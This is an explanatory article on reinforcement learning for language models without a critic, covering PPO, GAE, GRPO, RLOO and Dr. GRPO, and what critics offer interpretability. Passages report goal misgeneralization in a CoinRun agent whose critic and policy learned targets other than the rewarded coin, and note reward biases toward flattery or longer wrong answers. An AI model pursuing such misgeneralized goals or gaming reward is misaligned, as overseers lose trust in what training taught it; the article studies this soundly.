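# Reinforcement learning without a critic in language models, and what it leaves for interpretability to read

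## What does a critic do, and why would anyone want to read one?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule gives the outcome a number, called the reward, and an update makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, to make answers more helpful or reasoning more often correct. The setup they first adopted trains two neural networks together. One is the policy, which is the language model itself, and the other is the critic, which predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the policy will go on to receive.

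Most reasoning models since 2024 have learned without a critic. Methods such as GRPO and RLOO replace it with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, so the developer doesn't need a second large network. This also removes a component that interpretability researchers had reason to care about, because a critic keeps predicting the reward as the model writes its answer.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

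Much of the terminology comes from games and robotics, where an agent observes a state, takes an action and sees the state change. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives the usual translation to language. The state, or prefix, is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far. The action is the choice of the next token, from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token $a_t$ after the prefix $s_t$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Appending a token to a prefix always yields the same longer prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, together with its reward.

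In the simplest setup, the reward comes once, at the end. For a math problem, an automatic check may give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended chat, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to grade finished responses. The return from any point in a rollout is the sum of the rewards from there on. Research on games commonly discounts later rewards, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) follows standard practice for text and leaves them undiscounted, because a response always ends. Every prefix in the rollout then has the same return, the final reward $R$, so a decisive token in a thousand-token solution gets the same number as the filler around it. Working out which actions contributed to the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

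Value functions are the classic tool for it. Three definitions suffice:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

The value $V(s_t)$ is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from the prefix $s_t$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the policy will end up with a correct answer. The action value $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the same expectation once the next token is fixed as $a_t$. The advantage $A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$ measures how much better that token is than what the policy does on average from that prefix. Adding a token to a prefix gives exactly one new prefix, so $Q(s_t, a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$ except at the last token, where it equals the reward. The advantage of any earlier token is therefore the change in value from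 adding it.

### One solution, step by step

Take the question "A jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before?" A weak model often adds 20 percent to 80 and answers 96. Suppose a model gets the question right four times in ten and produces the rollout below. The numbers are invented, and each line counts as one action.

| Text added | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
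|---|---|---|
| (the question alone) | 0.4 | |
| 1. "The sale price is 80 dollars." | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2. "That is 80 percent of the old price." | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| 3. "So I need to divide 80 by 0.8." | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4. "The old price was 100 dollars." | correct, reward 1 | +0.1 |

Line 1 only repeats the question, so its advantage is 0. Line 2 avoids the usual mistake and has an advantage of +0.5, nearly all of the total. Line 3 follows from line 2, so its advantage is also 0. Line 4 has an advantage of +0.1, because the model would still have made a mistake there one time in ten. The four advantages add up to 0.6, the difference between the reward of 1 and the 0.4 expected at the start. If the model had got the division wrong and written a wrong number, line 4's advantage would have been −0.9, and line 2's would still have been +0.5.

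Real solutions look much like this. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) estimated such probabilities for solutions to competition math problems by feeding each partial solution back to the model, sampling new continuations and averaging their rewards. Most steps had little or no advantage over the step before. But this method requires generating a lot of extra text. A critic network can be used instead, and it takes less computation because it predicts a value at every token in a single pass over the response.

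### From advantages to an update

The training signal reaches the policy through the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that expected reward rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward. For each token in a rollout, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in weights that would make this token more likely after this prefix. The advantage sets the size and sign of the step. The update makes tokens that did better than average more likely and tokens that did worse less likely, and a token with zero advantage contributes nothing.

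REINFORCE, the oldest method of this family, instead weights every token by the raw reward $R$. The advantage version subtracts a baseline, here the value $V(s_t)$. This leaves the expected update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero, as Shen and colleagues show: $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. The same holds for any baseline that does not depend on the chosen token. A good baseline greatly reduces the noise in the update, and *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) argues that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. Nobody knows the true advantage, so the trainer has to estimate it.

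### The critic's place in PPO

The standard algorithm for training a policy with a critic is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates. To keep the policy from drifting too far from the version that produced the batch, PPO uses clipping, which takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Across seven robotics tasks, the version with clipping scored 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0, while the version without clipping or any other limit scored −0.39.

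PPO came to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts at least four models in memory at once. The first is the policy, which writes the responses. The second is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. To keep the policy close to the reference, the trainer subtracts a small penalty at each token that the policy gives a higher probability than the reference does. The third is the reward model, which scores the finished response, though an automatic check can replace it in math or coding. The fourth is the critic, which also outputs a score, but it predicts from partial responses and keeps learning as the policy changes, whereas the reward model grades complete responses and stays fixed.

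In the RLHF setup that Shen and colleagues describe, the reward includes the per-token penalties, so the critic predicts the final score minus the penalties still to come. A critic's output can be read as a plain success probability only when the reward is right-or-wrong and the trainer leaves the penalty out of it.

Physically, a critic is a language model with a different last layer. At each token the network computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers $\mathbf{h}_t$. An ordinary language model turns this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A critic has a value head instead, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

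$$V(s_t) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_t + b,$$

a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state plus a constant. Some implementations use a small two-layer network in place of the weighted sum. The rest of the critic has to come from somewhere, and in RLHF it is often a copy of the reward model, the choice in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024); other implementations start from the fine-tuned or the base language model.

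The policy and critic can also be two heads on one network body, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls a common way to implement PPO. This matters for interpretability because, with a shared body and a linear value head, the critic's prediction is a weighted sum of the policy's own hidden state. When the networks are separate, the critic computes its prediction from its own hidden state, and the policy may or may not represent anything similar.

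The critic learns by regression. After each batch of rollouts, the trainer adjusts the critic's weights $\phi$ to shrink the squared error

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $G_t$ is the return that followed the prefix $s_t$. In the jacket example $G_t$ is 1 at every prefix, because the answer turned out right, and in a failed rollout it would be 0 at every prefix. No label says 0.4 or 0.9 anywhere. The critic can only arrive at such numbers by seeing many similar prefixes with mixed outcomes, since the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those outcomes. How well critics manage this in long reasoning is a separate matter, and the record is mixed.

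### How much to trust the critic: GAE and lambda

Given a critic, there are two obvious ways to estimate the advantage of an action. One is to take the final reward and subtract the critic's prediction at that point. The other is to look only one step ahead and take the change in the critic's prediction, which gives the temporal-difference error

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

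with $r_t$ the reward at that step, usually zero before the end, and the value after the end set to zero. This second way is an instance of bootstrapping: the critic's own later prediction stands in for the final reward that the rollout has yet to reach. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, covers everything in between. Without discounting it reads

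$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the estimate looks. For the jacket problem, with a critic that happens to be exactly right, it works out like this:

| Line | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the price | 0 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| 2. Finds the right relation | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
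| 3. Sets up the division | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 4. States the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimates match the true advantages. At $\lambda = 1$ the empty first line gets as much credit as the decisive second one. Over many rollouts, though, the first line's credit averages zero, because success follows it four times in ten, for a credit of 0.6, and failure six times in ten, for a credit of $-0.4$. The $\lambda = 1$ estimate is therefore noisy but correct on average, whatever the critic outputs.

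Suppose instead that the critic is inaccurate and predicts 0.4 at every prefix, even after line 2 has settled the problem. At $\lambda = 0$, lines 1 to 3 now get no credit and the last line gets the full 0.6, and more data won't correct this while the critic stays wrong. This is why Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than noise, which more samples can average out. A $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate, so the choice of $\lambda$ depends on how accurate one expects the critic to be.

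### Why interpretability researchers want to read critics

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes from its internal numbers, which usually come without labels. A researcher who finds a pattern of activity in a language model therefore has to argue for what it represents. A critic's output needs less argument because its intended meaning is known in advance: the critic is trained to predict reward. It gives one prediction per token, in units of reward. A researcher can see where in a response the prediction jumps, test whether changing a sentence moves it, or trace which inputs raise or lower it. If the prediction rose whenever a draft began to flatter the user, that would be a reason to suspect that the reward favors flattery.

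Researchers have read critics this way in small game-playing agents. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced the value predictions of an agent in CoinRun, a simple platform game, to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. It attributed one brief jump in the prediction, from 95 to 98 percent, to a yellow-brown background shape that the network had mistaken for a coin. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) edited single items in Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. In 95.6 percent of the states tested, the critic valued having a diamond together with the iron pickaxe needed to mine it above having either one alone or neither. The paper proposes such tests for finding unsafe shortcuts before those shortcuts consistently influence behavior.

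### Reward, value and goal

Treating the critic as a way to see the model's goals conflates three things that can differ.

Reward is the number that training gave to a response. It comes from the scoring rule, so one can look it up without inspecting any network. Value is the critic's prediction of that number, and it depends on the policy's skill as well as the scoring rule. If a model is poor at geometry, the critic will assign low values to geometry prompts even though a correct proof would earn full reward. Those values will rise as the model improves, while the scoring rule stays the same. The policy's goal is what its behavior steers toward, including in situations that training never covered. PPO uses the critic only to compute updates, and the trained policy chooses its actions without the critic's output, so the critic's values and the policy's goal may not agree in unfamiliar situations.

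Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that all three differed in one agent. They trained it with PPO on a version of CoinRun in which only the coin gave reward, and the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level, a result that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced. They then compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The prediction was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This result need not hold for other trained networks, since the critic Hilton and colleagues studied did respond to coins on the original version of the game.

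So far the critic and the policy might still have shared a mistaken target, the end wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. The reward had been for the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. These three targets coincided on the training levels, so high scores there did not reveal the difference. The experiment shows that a critic and a policy can diverge, and that someone who had read only this critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. But the agent was small and the test deliberately strange, so the experiment cannot establish how often critics and policies diverge in language models.

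## How do GRPO and RLOO replace the critic with a group average?

In PPO, the critic supplies a baseline and divides credit among the tokens of a response. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) get the baseline from a group of responses instead. For each prompt, the trainer samples several responses from the policy, scores them, and compares each reward with the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so these methods don't divide credit among tokens.

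### Where the group baseline came from

REINFORCE has had baselines since Ronald Williams published it in 1992. A simple baseline is the running average of all rewards so far in training, which takes almost no computation but is the same for every prompt. If a model's average reward is 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones, a baseline of 0.5 gives most responses to easy prompts a positive advantage and most responses to hard prompts a negative one. Much of the update then reflects which prompts happened to be in the batch.

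Kool and colleagues (2019) proposed sampling several outputs for each input and using the average reward of the others as each output's baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought this estimator to RLHF. They objected to PPO's computational demands and doubted that language models need a critic to reduce noise. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates should vary less than those of a robot that starts from random behavior. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO at several values of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

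Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate across the datasets and models tested, and RLOO also beat PPO in every comparison. The tasks were chat and summarization, scored by a reward model. The result may not carry over to long mathematical solutions, where a single step can decide the outcome.

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in the same month, February 2024. Their paper, *DeepSeekMath*, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. First, the critic is typically another model about as large as the policy. Training with the Adam optimizer commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy and two running averages. A 7-billion-parameter critic therefore needs about 112 GB before it processes any text, more than an 80 GB accelerator can hold. Second, the reward model usually scores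 only the last token, which makes it harder to train a critic that is accurate at every token. *DeepSeekMath* adds that reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so a method that compares answers within a group suits them.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions, with 64 responses per question, and it outscored every open model of up to 70 billion parameters on two standard math benchmarks of the time. DeepSeek then used GRPO for its general models V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and later for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline with two rounds of reinforcement learning, the second of which also aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. After R1, open-source developers largely abandoned critics. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*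 that these developers wanted to save memory and simplify their code, and that they found critics' value estimates unreliable.

### The three advantage formulas

Suppose the trainer samples $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a prompt $x$, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Write $\bar R$ for their mean and $\sigma_R$ for their standard deviation. RLOO, GRPO and a later revision called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") compute the advantage of response $i$ as

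$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \bar R.$$

RLOO puts its advantage straight into the policy gradient. GRPO puts its advantage into PPO's clipped objective, which gives a number $m_{i,t}$ for each token, and averages these numbers over the response to get $M_i$:

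$$m_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right), \qquad M_i = \frac{m_{i,1} + \dots + m_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}.$$

The full objective averages $M_i$ over the group and subtracts a penalty:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M_1 + \dots + M_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\epsilon$ sets the width of the clipping band. The last term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, with strength $\beta$. PPO includes this penalty in the reward, but GRPO moves it into the objective, so the group average is taken over scores without the penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues' version of RLOO keeps the penalty in the reward.

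When the only reward comes at the end of a response, every token in that response gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a second reward model scores every reasoning step, so the advantage can change within a response.

### Why the baseline does no harm

Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged. But a group baseline varies with the other randomly sampled responses, so the argument needs one more step to cover it.

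Let $u(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the change in weights that makes the whole response $y$ more likely. It is the sum of the same quantity over the response's tokens. Let $b$ be any baseline, random or not, that is independent of $y$ once the prompt is fixed. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b\,u(y) \mid x\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,b \mid x\,]\;\mathbb{E}[\,u(y) \mid x\,] = 0.$$

The first equality holds because independence lets the average of a product split into a product of averages. The second holds because $u(y)$ averages to zero, as in the single-token case, since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. So $\mathbb{E}[(R - b)\,u(y)] = \mathbb{E}[R\,u(y)]$, and the baseline changes only the noise.

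RLOO meets the condition because the trainer samples the responses separately, and the baseline for each response uses only the other responses' rewards. Without this condition, the baseline could even be the response's own reward, in which case every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO do include the response's own reward in the mean, so they break the condition. The damage turns out to be trivial. Write $\bar R_{-i}$ for the average of the other $G-1$ rewards. Then

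$$R_i - \bar R = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\,\bar R_{-i}}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\right).$$

Including the response's own reward in the group average shrinks every advantage by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. With eight responses, the update is 12.5 percent smaller than RLOO's but has the same direction, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for the smaller size. Only GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the direction of the update.

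### Eight attempts at one question

The model answers the earlier question about the discounted jacket correctly four times in ten. If the trainer samples eight responses and three are correct, the group mean is $3/8 = 0.375$.

This mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt value, which is the value before the model has written anything. Here, that is the model's success rate $p$ on the question. Each response is an independent trial that succeeds with probability $p$, so the mean of $G$ trials equals $p$ on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, here about 0.17. The group's mean of 0.375 is a reasonable estimate of the true 0.4, but a model with a success rate of 0.2 or 0.6 could easily have produced the same result. Ahmadian and colleagues call their baseline "akin to a parameter-free value-function", and the trainer estimates it again at every step.

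In RLOO, each correct response has a baseline of 2/7, because two of the other seven are correct, and gets an advantage of $+0.71$. Each wrong response has a baseline of 3/7 and gets $-0.43$. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 3/8 from every reward, which gives $+0.625$ and $-0.375$, and then divides by the standard deviation, 0.484, to get $+1.29$ and $-0.77$. The table compares this group with others of the same size. Each cell gives the advantage of a correct response, then that of a wrong one.

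| Correct out of 8 | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +1.00 / −0.14 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.71 / −0.43 | +0.63 / −0.38 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 4 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 / −1.00 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 / none |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all eight responses to a prompt are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. GRPO's formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. The prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any penalty for drifting from the reference model, even though the model generated eight responses to it.

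There is another way to see this. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the leave-one-out gradient as an average over all pairs of responses in the group, where each pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(u(y_i) - u(y_j)\right)\left(R_i - R_j\right).$$

Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic. A pair with equal rewards contributes zero. A mixed pair, with one correct and one wrong response, makes the correct response more likely and the wrong one less likely. A group of three correct and five wrong responses has 28 pairs, 15 of them mixed. A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong has no mixed pairs.

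### How often a group is wasted

If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that all responses in a group of eight agree is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is under 2 percent for the jacket question, but 66 percent for a question the model solves one time in twenty and 92 percent for one it solves one time in a hundred. Very easy questions waste just as many groups. At a success rate of one in twenty, groups of 64 reduce the waste to about 4 percent but require eight times as many responses per question.

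The average update is still correct despite the wasted groups. If the trainer knew that the success rate was 0.05, it would give each response in an all-wrong group an advantage of $-0.05$, pushing the model slightly away from those responses. The group method gives these responses zero advantage and makes a larger push in the occasional mixed group. Over many groups, the two methods give the same average update.

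Many trainers discard groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and sample other prompts until the batch is full, a step known as dynamic sampling. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that in the remaining groups, the estimated advantages of correct responses are too low on hard prompts and too high on sufficiently easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it. The error arises because discarding unanimous groups skews the sample. At a success rate of 0.05, a group of eight is kept only if it contains at least one correct response, so the average success rate in the kept groups is 0.15, three times the true value.

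This does not contradict the proof above, which averages over all groups. The discarded groups would have contributed zero to an RLOO or Dr. GRPO update, so replacing them with fresh random prompts makes the average update larger without changing its direction. The selection matters more when the logged numbers are used as measurements, because a training log that keeps only mixed groups makes hard prompts look easier than they are and easy prompts look harder.

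### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified two biases in the GRPO objective and proposed Dr. GRPO to correct them. One bias comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$, which averages over the tokens of each response. Short correct responses get a larger update per token than long ones, so the model learns to be brief when it is right. The same factor reduces the per-token penalty for long wrong responses. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of one with 100 tokens, so training favors longer wrong answers.

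DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on worked examples, wrote longer responses as training went on. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of this growth, which many readers took as a sign of deepening reasoning. When they removed the bias, wrong answers stopped getting longer and reasoning performance held up. Several popular open-source versions of PPO made the same mistake as GRPO by dividing by response length.

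They also object to dividing by $\sigma_R$. When a group's answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages large. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Dr. GRPO drops both divisions and, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

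With right-or-wrong rewards, one can work out exactly which objective the division produces. Without it, the expected update for a prompt follows $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises the success rate. In very large groups the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO follows

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\right).$$

GRPO thus maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$. Zhou and colleagues credit the proof to Davis and Recht (2025). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they distribute effort differently across prompts during training. GRPO's weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is lowest for a prompt that the model solves half the time and grows without limit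 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

In small groups the effect is much weaker than this limit suggests, because a hard prompt produces many groups in which every reward is the same, and those groups add nothing to the update. For a finite group, the expected GRPO update is $\nabla_\theta\, p$ times the average of $\sigma_R$ over groups, divided by $p(1-p)$. The table shows how much weight GRPO gives a small gain in success rate, compared with the same gain on a prompt with a 50 percent success rate.

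| Success rate on the prompt | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% (or 80%) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5% (or 95%) | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1% (or 99%) | 1 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Whether this weighting is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Extra weight on hard prompts may be useful, but the formula gives as much extra weight to prompts the model has nearly mastered. The case against the division is stronger when rewards are continuous. If two responses score 0.70 and 0.71, GRPO gives them advantages of $-1$ and $+1$, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues mostly left out the division in their simulated control tasks because the spread of rewards could differ between groups by orders of magnitude.

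### How close is a group to a perfect baseline?

Zhou and colleagues also use the pair formula to work out how much accuracy the group method loses compared with an imaginary "oracle" trainer that uses the true prompt value as its baseline. They split the error of the group gradient into two uncorrelated parts. One is the oracle's error, whose expected square shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. The other comes from estimating the baseline, and its expected square shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/G^2$, so the group method approaches the oracle's accuracy as groups grow.

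They checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of a small Qwen model, measuring how far each estimated gradient fell from the true one. REINFORCE without a baseline did worst in every case. The group method was close to the oracle at $G = 8$ and nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 or 64. This fits a rough calculation in which a baseline from $G-1$ other responses raises the variance of the advantage by a fraction $1/(G-1)$, which doubles it at $G = 2$ and adds a seventh at $G = 8$.

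The oracle in this comparison uses the value of the prompt but no information from the response. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better, provided that the size of $u(y)$ is uncorrelated with the reward. Neither result covers a critic, whose baseline changes as the response unfolds, so an accurate critic could still beat the oracle by crediting the right tokens.

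### More attempts or more questions?

A larger group gives a better baseline, but rollouts are expensive, and with a fixed number of them a larger group means fewer prompts in each batch. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out the cost of that. Let $N$ be the total number of rollouts in a batch, $G$ the number per prompt, and $N/G$ the number of prompts. Suppose for now that each prompt has a fixed baseline from some outside source. The gradient from a single rollout varies for two reasons: responses to the same prompt differ, with covariance $\Sigma_w$, and prompts pull the weights in different directions, with covariance $\Sigma_b$. Averaging $G$ responses to a prompt reduces the first to $\Sigma_w/G$ and does nothing to the second. Averaging over $N/G$ prompts then divides both by $N/G$:

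$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{\Sigma_w}{N} + \frac{G}{N}\,\Sigma_b.$$

The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts. For a fixed total, the second grows with the number of rollouts per prompt. With 1,024 rollouts, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 reduces the number of prompts from 128 to 16 and multiplies the second term by eight. If a good baseline didn't require several rollouts per prompt, the best choice would be one rollout per prompt.

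Choi and colleagues tested the formula on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by comparing one rollout per prompt with eight rollouts per prompt on an eighth as many prompts. Groups of eight gave noisier gradients at each stage of training they checked, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when all were math. To isolate the effect of using fewer prompts, they took the baselines for both arms from eight additional rollouts per prompt, generated beforehand. The test therefore confirms that using fewer prompts makes gradients noisier, but it does not count the additional rollouts used for the one-rollout arm's baselines. A trainer without a critic would not have these baselines, and Choi and colleagues go on to predict them from the policy's own hidden states.

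A group baseline needs at least two rollouts, and its own error adds a third term. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the noise at a fixed budget is proportional to

$$c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G},$$

where $c_1$ measures the differences between prompts, $c_2$ the differences between responses to one prompt, and $c_3$ the error from estimating the baseline. The best group size is $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. It depends on the model and the questions, but not on the budget or the length of training. Diverse prompts make $c_1$ larger and favor small groups.

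The experiments suggest that accuracy does not depend much on group size. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with 1,024 rollouts per step and group sizes from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at nearly every checkpoint, but with five runs per setting, most of the differences were not statistically significant. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at the same budget ranged only from 74.9 to 78.2 percent across group sizes, with one run per setting and no smooth trend.

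Choi and colleagues also compared RLOO, using two rollouts per prompt, with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, using eight, at equal compute. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, RLOO scored 56.4 and DAPO 56.8 on one model, and RLOO scored 48.3 and DAPO 48.0 on another. The two methods differ in more than group size, so this isn't a clean test of the formula. Still, RLOO did about as well as DAPO even though its baseline came from a single other response, and so could only be 0 or 1 with right-or-wrong rewards, while DAPO's came from eight.

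### What a group average can be read for

If the log keeps every group, the group mean is a correct estimate of prompt value on average, for any policy, and its margin of error is known. For the jacket question, the standard error falls from 0.17 with eight responses to 0.06 with 64. A critic's prediction has neither guarantee, and it can be far off in long reasoning.

But the group mean estimates the value of only one prefix, the prompt. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe RLOO's baseline as a Monte Carlo estimate of value for the initial state alone. In the jacket solution, the first line left the chance of success unchanged and the second raised it from 0.4 to 0.9. With three correct responses out of eight, RLOO gives every token in both lines an advantage of $+0.71$. If another response contains the same good second line and then gets the division wrong, every token in it gets $-0.43$,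 including those in the good line. These errors average out over many rollouts, so the policy can still learn which lines help, but the trainer never computes a number that shows which ones they are.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that training without a critic still involves value information. When the trainer computes an update, it passes a signal backward from later tokens to earlier ones through the network's attention layers. In an idealized model where tokens are continuous, this signal equals, on average, the rate at which value changes with the hidden state. For real tokens, the match is approximate, and the bound on the error is tighter when the policy is nearly certain of its next token. Even if the argument holds, the signal is a vector of sensitivities that exists only while the trainer computes the update, and it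 doesn't predict the reward for a particular sentence.

The group mean is a number, recorded in the training log if the developer keeps one. No network computes it, so there are no hidden states to probe and no way to trace which words in the prompt raised or lowered it. Because it describes the policy that produced that batch, it goes out of date as training continues. Anyone with the model and the scoring rule can compute a new mean by sampling more responses, but they need new samples for each change to the prompt and each point within a response whose value they want to know.

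## How accurately do learned critics estimate value in long reasoning?

Researchers check a critic's predictions against the average reward the policy gets when it finishes the same prefix many times. This average is a better estimate of value than the single outcome the critic learns from in each response.

### Checking predictions against fresh continuations

If 192 of 256 fresh continuations of a half-written response reach the correct answer, the value of that prefix is about 0.75. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.03 with 256 continuations and 0.04 with 128, and it is smaller when nearly all continuations succeed or nearly all fail. The drawback is the amount of computation, since testing one response at 20 points takes 5,120 continuations at 256 per point.

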